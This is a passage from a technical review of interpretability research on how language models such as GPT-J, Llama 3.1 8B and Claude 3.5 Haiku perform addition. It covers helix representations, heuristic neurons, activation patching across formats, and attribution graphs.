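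Their main test was a form of activation patching. To test the formula on 37 + 45, they would run the model on a sum with a different first number, such as 12 + 45, and replace the vector at the 12 with the formula's vector for 37. The better the formula captures what the model uses, the more the logit of 82 should rise. The table shows the average rise in GPT-J at the best layer, for addition and five other tasks:

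| Task | Real vector | Helix | Circles only | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

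For addition, the helix achieves 86 percent of the real vector's effect, compared with 74 percent for the principal components and 37 percent for the polynomial in $a$. Principal components are the directions in which the vectors vary most, and they can do worse than the helix because addition may not depend on all of that variation.

A formula with nine terms might fit almost anything, so Kantamneni and Tegmark repeated the fit with the numbers in random order. The shuffled helix had no causal effect. When they fitted the real helix to 80 percent of the numbers and patched with the other 20 percent, it still outperformed the principal components. Removing the helix's directions from GPT-J's vectors damaged addition about as much as removing the vectors entirely. The helix also did well at the operand positions in Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

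This is strong evidence that GPT-J uses the helix for addition and, at least when subtracting 23, for subtraction. For multiplication, division and solving equations, the principal components did better than the helix, so the model probably uses some structure for those tasks that the helix lacks.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether adding lengths along a line, without circles, could explain GPT-J's addition. Their line fitted the model's number vectors almost perfectly ($R^2$ = 0.997), but for sums below 100 it gave the right answer less than 20 percent of the time, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80 percent of the time. On a long line, a tiny error is enough to turn 82 into 83, which are far apart on a circle with period 2 or 10.

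### Four stages in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds in four stages:

1. It represents each operand as a helix at the operand's own position.
2. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. MLPs 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the answer, with some help from attention.
4. MLPs 19 to 27 and a few heads convert this helix into scores for the answer tokens.

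The best evidence for an answer helix comes from a patching experiment. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the last token's vector with the formula's vector for $a+b$, and at some layers this nine-term formula worked better than 27 principal components.

For the second stage, they found that 20 of the 448 heads had 84 percent of the effect of all heads together. They sorted these 20 by whether each head affects the logits directly or through later components, and by which helices best reproduce its effect. Eleven are operand heads, which attend to the two numbers and pass on their helices. Five are answer heads, nearly all in layers 24 to 26, which attend to the last token and pass on what earlier MLPs have written there. The other four are mixed heads in layers 15 to 18, which handle both the operands and the answer and may help build the answer helix.

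The division of the 20 heads into 11, 5 and 4 is partly a choice, because the simplified outputs kept almost 80 percent of the heads' effect with four mixed heads and still kept 70 percent with none. The answer heads could also help explain the results in GPT-2 XL. If that model has similar heads, its attention layers would output remainders that its MLPs had computed.

Eleven MLPs, all between layers 14 and 27, produced 95 percent of the effect of all 28. The answer helix fitted the outputs of MLPs 14 to 18 better with each layer, and these outputs affected the logits mostly through later components. From layer 19 on, the helix fitted less well and more of the effect went directly to the logits. Kantamneni and Tegmark interpret this as the model building the answer helix up to layer 18 and reading it from layer 19 on.

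They also looked at single neurons. About 1 percent of GPT-J's neurons, 4,587 in all, were enough to solve 80 percent of the prompts when they set the rest to their averages. For each of these neurons, they modelled the preactivation, the number that enters the neuron's activation function:

$$N(a,b) = \sum_{t \in \{a,\,b,\,a+b\}} \left[c_t\, t + \sum_{T} c_{T,t} \cos\tfrac{2\pi (t - d_{T,t})}{T}\right]$$

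$T$ again takes the values 2, 5, 10 and 100, and the $c$ and $d$ terms are adjustable, giving 27 adjustable numbers per neuron. This is few compared with the 10,000 sums the formula has to describe. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the true preactivations with the formula's values, the model kept about 75 percent of its performance. Neurons in MLPs 14 to 18 depended mostly on waves in $a$ and $b$, and later neurons mostly on waves in $a+b$, as expected from the proposed stages.

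The conversion into answer tokens is less well understood. Among GPT-J's wrong numerical answers, 46 percent were 10 too low and 28 percent were 10 too high. Forgotten carries don't seem to explain the answers that were 10 too low, because these were no more common when the last digits added up to 10 or more. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the errors occur when the model converts the answer helix into scores for answer tokens. These scores often rise and fall with period 10, so numbers 10 away from the answer also score highly. But they found that each neuron's effect on the scores is too complex for a simple trigonometric formula.

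### The missing multiplication

The Clock must turn waves in $a$ and $b$ into waves in $a+b$, which requires products such as $\cos wa \cos wb$. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate this step. They showed that the model takes in operand helices and produces an answer helix, and they hypothesised that it uses trigonometric identities to get from one to the other.

GPT-J's neurons don't multiply two inputs directly, but a curved activation function can have a similar effect. If a neuron squared the sum $\cos wa + \cos wb$, for example, its output would include the term

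$$2\cos wa \cos wb = \cos(w(a+b)) + \cos(w(a-b))$$

The useful wave in $a+b$ comes with an equally strong wave in $a-b$, which other neurons would have to cancel. Finding neurons that cancel it would be good evidence for the Clock. The preactivation formula has no term for $a-b$, so the fits could not reveal such a wave or distinguish the Clock from the Pizza, whose scores depend on $a-b$.

Llama 3.1 8B has gated MLPs, which multiply two terms. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) later identified 28 neurons in that model that may combine the operands this way. Yet the answer helix fitted the last token less well in Llama than in GPT-J or Pythia. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that gated MLPs allow other methods, and think Llama likely uses a modified algorithm. In a blog post about their paper, they write that language models probably use "multiple algorithms coupled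 together".

### What a good fit can't establish

Kantamneni and Tegmark take the answer helix as "compelling evidence" that all three models use the Clock. But the models represent numbers as helices, so they could represent an answer that way regardless of how they computed it.

If each neuron in the toy lookup table wrote the answer's helix at the last token instead of promoting the answer directly, the formula for $a+b$ would fit the last token perfectly. Patching with the formula would always produce the right answer, even though no neuron had added any angles. An ensemble of rules could do the same. One rule could write the point for 2 on the circle with period 10, and another could write a rough position on the circle with period 100.

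Feucht and colleagues found a case of this gap between representation and computation. Llama 3.1 8B represents the months as a circle, but to find the month six months after August, it first adds 8 and 6 as ordinary numbers rather than rotating the circle.

The steering experiments of Štefánik and colleagues have a similar limitation. When a model got a multiplication or division wrong, they pushed its activations towards the wave pattern for the correct answer. At the best layers, this corrected up to 30 percent of multiplication errors and 42 percent of division errors. Later layers can evidently use the pattern, but the researchers supplied the correct answer themselves, so the corrections reveal little about how the model calculates.

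They also trained probes that assume a wave-like representation. These probes recovered sums earlier in the network than we would expect from the gradual refinement that Zhou and colleagues describe. This is weak evidence that the model had finished adding by then, because a trained probe can do part of the calculation itself.

The neuron fits provide better evidence about the computation because they describe the neurons' inputs as well as their outputs. They are much stronger evidence against a simple lookup table than against a bag of heuristics. Each neuron in a simple lookup table would respond to a single pair of numbers, and a few waves cannot reproduce that pattern.

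### Two readings of the same neurons

Like Kantamneni and Tegmark, Nikankin and colleagues found that one or two percent of the neurons perform most of the computation. The two papers may disagree partly because they measured neurons at different points. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the values before the activation function, while Nikankin and colleagues plotted the values after it. In GPT-J, the activation function reduces most negative values to almost zero, which turns a smooth wave with period 10 into a cut-off wave that can fit the label "ends in 8".

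The two explanations also overlap in how they describe what neurons promote. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that neurons often promote answers with the same period that they respond to. This would also be true of a heuristic neuron that fires when the result ends in 8 and promotes numbers ending in 8.

The two readings can still make different predictions. A wave with period 100 that peaks at a result of 65 peaks again at 165, whereas a rule for results between 50 and 80 covers only that range. Neuron 12439 in Llama 3 8B, which responds to differences between 150 and 180, doesn't look like a wave with period 100, because such a wave would also respond to differences between 50 and 80. It might follow a wave with a longer period, or no wave at all. The helix experiments don't settle this, because they covered only operands below 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that some of the Llama neurons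 in Nikankin and colleagues' paper behave unlike any they found in GPT-J.

A single algorithm would also require the neurons to work together, as the evenly spread neurons of the small models did. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a formula to each neuron separately and did not report a comparable pattern across neurons, so their results are compatible with many wave-like rules that happen to share the same periods.

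Their test was stricter in one respect than the experiments on heuristics, because they replaced the neurons' values with the formula's predictions and measured how much performance remained. Nikankin and colleagues removed neurons but did not replace their activations with values predicted from the labels, so there is no figure for the heuristic account comparable to the 75 percent.

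## Moving activations between tasks and formats

Kantamneni and Tegmark worked out the answer themselves before patching its helix into GPT-J. Other researchers take a value the model computed on one task and insert it into a run on another. If the model uses one mechanism to solve "226 - 68 =", a story about 226 apples and a line of Python, a value from one of them should still work in the others. It should have no useful effect if the model uses a separate method for each format.

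A successful transfer is stronger or weaker evidence depending on what researchers move. An activation that already encodes the answer 158 may well produce 158 in another task if both tasks turn answers into tokens in the same way. Moving an intermediate step, such as the choice of subtraction, is a harder test because the receiving run still has to complete the calculation.

### The same neurons in symbols, stories and code

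*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* tests three Llama models on the same problems written as bare symbols, Python code and short word problems. All numbers were written in digits and every answer was a single token, but accuracy still varied with the format. Llama 3 8B got 75 percent of multiplications right in symbols, 97 percent in code and 65 percent in word problems. The model with 1 billion parameters got 21, 73 and 48 percent right, respectively.

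For each format, the researchers ranked the neurons at the last token by their effect on the answer, using only problems that the model solved. Patching every neuron takes a long time, so they first estimated the effects from gradients, which is called attribution patching. They then patched the 2,000 neurons with the largest estimated effects in each layer, one at a time.

The three rankings overlapped most when each list held the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. Overlap here is the number of neurons on all three lists divided by the number on at least one. It fell for longer lists, so the lower-ranked neurons are more specific to one format.

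Two ablation tests in the later layers (16 and up in Llama 3 8B) showed that the shared neurons matter. Both measured faithfulness, which is again based on the correct answer's logit, not accuracy. In the keep-only test, the researchers set all the other neurons in these layers to their averages. Keeping about 100 to 500 neurons per layer brought faithfulness for addition and subtraction close to the full model's. For multiplication and division, faithfulness rose more slowly as more neurons were kept. In the knock-out test, they ablated only the shared neurons, and faithfulness fell quickly. Ablating equally many random neurons had little effect.

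The researchers also labelled the shared neurons separately in each format, using the heuristic types from Nikankin and colleagues. In Llama 3 8B, 54 percent of the labelled addition neurons had exactly the same types in all three formats, compared with 5 percent when they shuffled the labels. For the other operators, exact agreement was between 20 and 25 percent. The neurons seem to keep similar roles, though a neuron near the threshold for a label could easily gain or lose it between formats. About a quarter of the shared addition neurons and almost half of the shared division neurons had no label.

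### Repairing failed answers

If the model solved the story about 226 apples but got "226 - 68 =" wrong, the researchers copied the shared neurons' activations at the last token of the story into the same neurons in the failed run. They did this for up to 600 problems in each direction of transfer.

With lists of 50 neurons per layer, the transfer corrected more than 97 percent of the failed symbolic additions and subtractions, whether the activations came from code or from word problems. It corrected 80 to 85 percent of the failed multiplications. For division, activations from word problems corrected about 90 percent, while those from code worked less reliably and did worse as the lists grew longer.

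The experiment had two controls. The first replaced the activations of random neurons and corrected almost nothing. This is a weak control, since most neurons have little effect on arithmetic. The second, the mismatched control, replaced the shared neurons' activations with those from a problem with different numbers. The researchers define the mismatched control but discuss only the random neurons when they interpret their results.

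The mismatched control is the more informative of the two. Suppose the activations come from 300 - 52. If the shared neurons carry an answer, the model should give 248. If they only put the model into a better state for doing arithmetic, it should give 158, the answer to the problem in its prompt.

The researchers conclude that a model fails in one format mainly because a shared circuit has the wrong activations, not because the format uses a different circuit. However, the activations they moved come from neurons in the later layers, where the model produces its answer. In symbolic addition, about four in five of the shared neurons' heuristic labels describe the result rather than the operands, so moving their activations probably moves the answer itself. The repair is therefore good evidence that the formats share a way of expressing answers, but weaker evidence for a shared way of calculating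 them.

### Moving the operation without the numbers

Taking the activation from a problem with no numerical answer avoids this difficulty. In *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) used word problems about unknown quantities, whose answer is an expression such as $x - y$. They took the vector at the last token of such a problem and moved it, one layer at a time, into Llama 3 8B's run on a numerical story whose answer is 5 + 3 = 8. From layer 13 on, this raised the probability of 2, the result of 5 - 3, and at layer 15 the model found 2 more likely than 8. The transfer also worked between unrelated stories and when the moved operation was multiplication or division.

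The moved vector contained no numbers, so the model must have applied the new operation to the 5 and 3 in its own prompt. Cheng and colleagues also moved vectors from a story about 5 + 3 into one about 11 - 7. At layer 14, the transfer shifted the model towards 18, the sum of 11 and 7. From layer 15 on, it increasingly shifted the model towards 8, because the vector now also carried the 5 and the 3. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the last token receives the operation at about layers 13 and 14 and the operands at layers 15 and 16, and that the calculation starts at about layer 18.

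This order shows that the operation and the operands are separate inputs to the calculation, which is compatible with a lookup table, an ensemble of rules or the Clock, since all three could use separate inputs. The order also suggests that the model processes stories and symbolic problems differently before the calculation. In "226 - 68 =", a head in layer 2 attends to the minus sign, but in a story the model has to infer the operation from words such as "eats".

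The operands may also take different routes, since the minimal attention route that Mamidanna and colleagues found for bare sums fails almost completely on stories and code. This doesn't conflict with the finding of shared neurons, because the tests of those neurons left all attention heads intact, and the same late neurons can use operands that arrive by different routes.

### When the numbers are words

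Neurons overlap much less when the numbers themselves are written in a different format, as de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) found in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*. They tested 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on 2,000 additions and subtractions, written in digits and as number words in English, Spanish and Italian, such as "forty-four plus twenty-two equals". For each format, they took the 1 percent of MLP neurons that contributed most to the model's own answer, right or wrong.

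| Format | Median accuracy | Overlap with the digit circuit | Share of neurons in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 | 25% |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 | 14% |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 | 13% |

The last column converts the overlap score into the percentage of each circuit's neurons that also belong to the digit circuit. Two random sets of this size would have about 1 percent of their neurons in common, so even the Italian overlap is far above chance.

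The low figures are partly due to the models' wrong answers. The study of symbols, stories and code selected neurons only on problems the model solved, whereas the models got most of the number-word problems wrong. De Varda and colleagues found that the models used the digit circuit more on the number-word problems they solved than on those they failed. When a model hardly used this circuit, its answer was almost always wrong. Heavy use made a correct answer more likely but didn't guarantee one.

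They confirmed the link by patching, running the models on a problem with plus and minus swapped while setting the digit circuit's neurons to their activations from the original problem. In 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, the more this restored the original answer, the more likely the model was to have solved the original problem. They note that none of this shows what the neurons compute. A bag of heuristics could work across several formats just as an algorithm could.

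### Six months after August

To learn what a shared mechanism computes, researchers need to move a quantity they can identify. Feucht and colleagues did this with months, weekdays and hours. They gave Llama 3.1 8B ordinary sums of numbers up to 100, and questions such as "What month is six months after August?" with steps of up to two full cycles.

The model's mistakes are one sign that it doesn't get from August to February by moving halfway round its circle of months, even though the two lie directly opposite each other. It got every question right when the answer fell in the same year, but only 55 percent right when the count passed December. A rotation would treat both cases alike, because January follows December on the circle just as any other month follows the one before it.

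Feucht and colleagues looked for the place where the model combines the month with the number of steps. At each layer, they trained a search for a few directions in the last token's vector that carry one quantity, such as the starting month. They then swapped only that part of the vector between two prompts:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + R R^{T}(h' - h)$$

Here $h$ is the vector in the receiving run, $h'$ is the vector from the other prompt, and the columns of $R$ are the directions the search found. There are 8 of these directions for months and weekdays, and up to 16 for hours and sums, out of 4,096. If the directions encode the starting month, a swap from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce December, which is two months after October.

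The critical step turned out to be the MLP in layer 18. The table gives the interchange intervention accuracy just before and just after it, on pairs of prompts kept out of the search:

| Task | Starting value, before | Steps to add, before | Result, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

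After this MLP, the success rate of swapping the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, presumably because the model had already used the month. The lower figures for addition suggest that the model has begun to combine two plain numbers before layer 18. At that layer, probes could not yet detect a circle of months or weekdays at the last token. They detected one reliably only from layers 22 to 25.

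### From sums to months and back

If layer 18 adds 6 and 8, its output for "six months after August" should be interchangeable with its output for "6 + 8 =". Feucht and colleagues tested this both ways, using the result directions they had found for each task.

First they moved the result of a sum into a question about months. A patch from "6 + 8 =" should make the model answer February, because month 14 is the second month of the next year. At layer 18, such patches produced the predicted answer at least 40 percent of the time in each of the three cyclic tasks. On the months task, the patches succeeded about as often as the model correctly answers comparable questions without a patch.

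In the other direction, patching activations from "six months after August" into any addition problem should give 14. The model produced the expected number in more than 60 percent of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high as correct, and never named a month. Month questions with the same answer but different sums gave different numbers. For example, when the answer was March, the patched model gave 3 or 15, depending on the sum in the original question.

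The patch also worked on questions that the model had got wrong, revealing the correct sum 63 percent of the time. For "twenty months after October", for example, the correct sum is 30. The model had often added correctly on these questions but failed to convert the sum into a month.

These transfers are stronger evidence than the repairs between formats, because the search for directions did not include training on moving values between tasks, and 14 is not the answer to any question about months. In the receiving run, the model has to turn 14 into February, or turn an unfinished calculation about August into a number token.

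Some of the patched answers were 100 too high. After a patch from "six months after August", the probability of 114 rose along with that of 14, and sometimes overtook it. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model never needs the hundreds digit for months, because the sums are so small. Fourier features would explain why the gap is exactly 100, because 14 and 114 have the same position on circles with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. If the patch supplies only these positions, the hundreds must come from the receiving run. A simple test of this explanation would be to check whether the error is more common when the receiving run's own sum is above 100.

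The weekday evidence is less consistent. If Monday is 1, the patched model's numbers were consistently 4 too high, and the researchers accounted for this shift when they patched in the other direction. In a later experiment, numbering Saturday as 0 gave the best results, but that numbering doesn't match the shift. The researchers chose both numberings after seeing results, and they don't claim to know how the model numbers the days.

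### Steering along the circles

To test whether the model uses these circles, Feucht and colleagues trained probes on ordinary sums to read the sum's position on circles of many periods. Periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 worked well. They then used the probes' directions to change the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours. For a target sum $n$, they set the two coordinates on the circle with period $T$ to

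$$\alpha\, r_T\left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi n}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi n}{T}\right)$$

where $r_T$ is the circle's radius in the original run and $\alpha$ is a scaling factor. "Four months after March" has the sum 7, for example, so setting the circles to 6 should change the answer from July to June.

On average, the answers followed the target in every task. Since the probes were trained only on sums, this shows that the cyclic tasks use the same circles as addition. But the researchers set $\alpha$ to 10, which makes the circles ten times their natural size. Results also varied between prompts, with steering working for most targets on "seven months after January" and largely failing on "three months after January".

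The model may therefore hold other information about the sum that a change of normal size does not override. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a blog post by Goodfire, the interpretability company that took part in the study, acknowledges this and calls the researchers' account "compelling, but incomplete".

### Twenty-eight neurons in layer 18

Feucht and colleagues then looked for the neurons that produce the sum. They measured how much of each layer-18 neuron's value vector lies within the result directions for addition, and kept the neurons that scored above 0.4, a threshold they chose by eye. This left 28 of the layer's 14,336 neurons. The same threshold gave 26 neurons for hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays, and all but one of these neurons were among the 28.

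They tested the 28 neurons by setting them to zero, by setting every other neuron in layer 18 to zero, and by reversing the sign of the 28 activations. The cyclic tasks in this table use steps of up to one full cycle:

| Task | Full model | Only the 28 kept in layer 18 | The 28 removed | Signs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 3.0% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 14.6% |
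| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 16.3% |

The 28 neurons therefore account for most of layer 18's contribution to these tasks. They don't add on their own. The other 31 layers stayed intact in every test, and some of them must also contribute to the sum, or the model could hardly solve 24 percent of additions without the 28 neurons.

The result held for several rewordings of the questions, but not all. For a question about a flight that leaves in a certain number of hours, the full model got only 39 percent right. Accuracy was 20 percent when only the 28 neurons in layer 18 were kept, and 23 percent when they were removed.

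Most of the 28 neurons show how the model could multiply a quantity from one operand by a quantity from the other, the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate. The activation of a neuron in a gated MLP is a product:

$$\alpha = \text{SiLU}(g \cdot h)\,(u \cdot h)$$

Here $h$ is the vector entering the MLP, $g$ and $u$ are the neuron's two fixed vectors, and SiLU keeps large positive values and shrinks negative ones towards zero. For 17 of the 28 neurons in the hours task, the dot product of $h$ with one fixed vector depends mainly on the starting hour, and the dot product with the other depends mainly on the number of hours to add. In neuron 8887, one factor is large when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the other is large when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5, so, for example, the neuron responds to six hours after 15:00.

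In ordinary addition, none of the 28 neurons separates the two operands this cleanly, and each factor depends on both. The evidence for multiplication is therefore clearer for clock times than for the plain sums that the dispute is mainly about.

### How the neurons add 18 and 4

The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A neuron with period 5 responds similarly to sums that differ by 5, and its value vector lies mostly in the plane of the period-5 circle. Different groups write in almost perpendicular directions, so they hardly interfere.

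Each group solves a small problem in modular addition. For "four hours after 18:00", the model needs the sum 22:

| Period | Remainder of 18 | Remainder of 4 | Remainder of 22 | Angle of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0° |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 144° |
| 10 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 72° |
| 20 | 18 | 4 | 2 | 36° |

On the circle with period 5, each of the group's six neurons contributes an arrow. The neuron's value vector sets the line the arrow lies along, and its activation sets the arrow's length and can reverse its direction. The sum of the arrows points at roughly 144 degrees, though most of them individually don't. When Feucht and colleagues varied the starting hour and kept the number of added hours fixed, the sum turned to roughly the right angle each time.

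A lookup table for remainders after division by 5 would need 25 neurons, one for each pair of remainders. The trigonometric identities for adding angles need only four products of coordinates, so a group of six neurons is much more consistent with angle addition than with a table. These plots don't distinguish the Clock from the Pizza, though, because they show only the direction of the combined arrow, and the two algorithms differ mainly in its length.

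The smallest group has two neurons. One responds when an even and an odd number give an odd sum, and the other when two even numbers give an even sum. Removing just these two moved probability from the correct answer to its neighbours. Neither description covers the sum of two odd numbers, so this pair looks more like two rules of thumb than a complete method for telling odd from even.

The four remainders in the table also don't determine the answer, because 2, 22, 42 and 62 have the same remainders for all four periods. Neurons with periods 50 and 100 could distinguish these numbers, but they were almost inactive on this prompt. The model still answers 22:00, so it must get the approximate size of the sum from somewhere else, perhaps from other neurons in the layer or from the operands. When only the 28 neurons remained in layer 18, most of the additional errors in ordinary addition occurred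 when both numbers were large. Feucht and colleagues take this as a sign that their threshold missed some neurons with long periods.

Many of the 28 neurons would look like heuristic neurons if researchers examined them one at a time. Neuron 8409 responds in the same way to seven hours after 06:00, seven months after June and seventeen hours after 16:00, whose sums are 13, 13 and 33. The method of Nikankin and colleagues might well label it as a neuron for results with a certain last digit. But we wouldn't expect independent rules of this kind to share a circle or to produce arrows that are correct only in combination. Within layer 18, the narrow neurons look like parts of a systematic calculation, though whether they count as one algorithm depends partly on how we define "algorithm".

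This is the most detailed evidence so far that a pretrained model adds with circles, but it covers only one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Feucht and colleagues did not trace how later layers turn 14 into February, and they tested only counting forwards. The same 28 neurons might also help with 226 - 68, but the natural first test would be a question such as "what month is four months before July?"

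## Tracing one calculation in a production model

Feucht and colleagues explained a single layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers at Anthropic followed one addition through all the layers of a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in October 2024. To do this, they had to study an approximation of the model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and applies it to 36 + 59. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) shows where else the same components are active.

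### How an attribution graph works

Ameisen and colleagues trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs. It consists of features, which are artificial neurons that stay at zero most of the time. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

$$\hat{y}^{\,l} = \sum_{k \le l} W^{k \to l} a^{k}$$

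Here $\hat{y}^{\,l}$ is the approximate MLP output at layer $l$, $a^{k}$ lists the activations of the features that read from layer $k$, and $W^{k \to l}$ contains what each of these features adds at layer $l$. Training penalises both inaccurate outputs and active features. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token.

To study one prompt, the researchers add the transcoder's errors back in as fixed terms and hold the attention patterns at the values they had in the original model. The approximation then produces exactly the model's output on that prompt. The input to each feature is now a plain sum, so they can calculate how much any earlier feature $s$ contributes to a later feature $t$:

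$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. These contributions are the arrows of an attribution graph, which runs from the prompt to the answer. The researchers remove the weakest parts, usually about nine in ten nodes, and group similar features by hand.

### Three paths to 95

The prompt was "calc: 36+59=". For each feature, Ameisen and colleagues made the same kind of heat map that Nikankin and colleagues had made for neurons, covering all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In these heat maps, called operand plots, a feature that depends on the sum produces diagonal lines, and one that depends on the last digits of both numbers produces a grid.

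The plots completely describe the features within this range, so the labels are more reliable than labels based on examples of text. When the researchers had only text examples, they mislabeled a feature for "6 + 9" as "the sum ends in 5".

The graph for 36 + 59 contains one path for the last digit and two for the size of the sum, at different levels of precision. These are the main steps for the last digit and the rough size:

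| Path | Operand feature | Combined feature | Result feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last digit | Add a number ending in 9 | A number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 | The sum ends in 5 |
| Rough size | Add a number near 57 | A number near 36 plus one near 60 | The sum is near 92 |

Late in the network, the paths combine to give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to the size estimate of 92. The estimate can therefore be a few units off without changing the answer, but an estimate of 88 would favour 85.

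Ameisen and colleagues call the combined features lookup-table features because each one works like an entry in an addition table. A complete table for last digits needs only 100 entries, one for each ordered pair of digits, compared with 10,000 for whole sums.

### Why the calculation needs a table

The table follows partly from how the features work. Suppose attention copies both numbers to "=", so that a feature's input is one quantity that depends on the first number plus another that depends on the second. Writing this input as $f(a,b) = u(a) + v(b)$ gives

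$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

Suppose a feature for "the sum is 5" adds separate contributions from each operand. Its total input for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 then equals its total input for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first total is positive, so is the second, and the feature must also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. No feature can therefore recognise a sum in one step from the separate operands. The model needs intermediate features that respond to narrower combinations, such as 6 and 9.

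Ameisen and colleagues apply this argument to the model's own neurons as well as to the transcoder. The argument wouldn't hold for the gated MLPs of the Llama models, whose neurons multiply two such quantities. A transcoder trained on a Llama model could therefore contain table entries that the model itself doesn't need.

### Suppressing parts of the calculation

Ameisen and colleagues checked the graph against Haiku itself by reversing the sign of each group of features and measuring what changed. Suppressing the feature for "ends in 6" weakened the whole last-digit path but left the size path mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the feature for "ends in 9" gave 91, although the same reasoning predicts 92, so the researchers warn against reading too much into the exact digits.

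Suppressing the operands' size features weakened the size path and left the last-digit path unchanged. Suppressing the "6 + 9" feature spread the model's probabilities over a range of about five numbers.

These results are good evidence that Haiku calculates the size and the last digit at least partly separately. However, the experiment uses the same fixed attention patterns as the graph, so some of the agreement between them is automatic. If an arrow connects two features directly, suppressing the first will almost certainly weaken the second. The effects on later features and on the answer are more informative. Reversing a feature's sign is also a stronger change than removing it, so side effects are more likely.

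### From one sum to a graph of heuristics

Ameisen and colleagues also examined connections that don't depend on the prompt, among features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums. Most of these connections made sense, with features for single operands feeding into lookup-table features, which fed into features for the sum. For example, the features that promote numbers ending in 5 receive input from "6 + 9", "7 + 8" and other entries whose sums end in 5. A smaller research model with 18 layers had the same structure but less precise features. It solved 98.6 percent of the sums, while Haiku solved 100 percent.

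Nikankin and colleagues had not traced such connections between their heuristic neurons, so Ameisen and colleagues call their own result a "Graph of Heuristics" rather than a bag. Later heuristics build on earlier ones, but many early features also promote answers directly. For example, the "6 + 9" feature raises the scores of all numbers ending in 5 without going through a feature that represents the sum.

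### The same table in dates and prices

Lindsey and colleagues found the "6 + 9" feature active in texts that contain no explicit addition. One was a table of astronomical measurements that each lasted about 39 minutes. The latest had begun at minute 6, so it should end at minute 45. Another was a table of costs that rose by about $9,000 a row, so the figure after $26,880 began with 35.

They tested a third case, a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When they replaced the "6 + 9" feature with the "9 + 9" feature, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected from the table.

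The model can also use the result of a table entry as an intermediate step. In a line of code that checks the value of (4 + 5) * 3, features for "4 + 5" push the model towards answering 9. Other features, which respond to the type of expression, lead it to use the 9 in the multiplication and answer 27.

These cases are evidence against memorised answers to whole sums, because a stored answer to "36+59=" would not help the model complete a citation. They show that the model reuses one entry of the table, but they provide less evidence about the rest of the calculation, because the size of the answer in *Polymer* depends partly on features for journals founded around 1960.

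### The model's explanation of its method

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it got 95, its reply gave the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. They traced the answer 95 in this longer conversation and found the same kinds of features as before. In the graph, the tens digit comes from an estimate of the whole sum rather than from a carried 1. Only the first step of the explanation, looking up 6 + 9, resembles what they found.

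Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text and learned to add through a separate process. Whatever the reason for the mismatch, asking a model how it adds can't show whether it uses heuristics or an algorithm.

### Heuristics or one procedure?

Ameisen and colleagues favour the first reading, concluding that the model uses several intermediate heuristics and that almost no feature represents the full answer until the last layers. Some important features also have no obvious role in a tidy method, including ones that promote numbers starting with 9 or 95 and one that promotes "simple" numbers, such as small numbers, 360 and multiples of 100.

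The same graph can also be described as a procedure that estimates the sum, looks up its last digit, and chooses the nearest number ending in that digit. The first two steps run in parallel, but they belong to one method because neither can produce 95 alone. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), a philosophy paper, takes this view of the circuit in Llama 3.1 8B. It describes parallel computations that are each ambiguous but together point to one answer, and treats them as parts of a general addition circuit. If this reading is right, the table should have all 100 entries, and each should feed into the same later steps.

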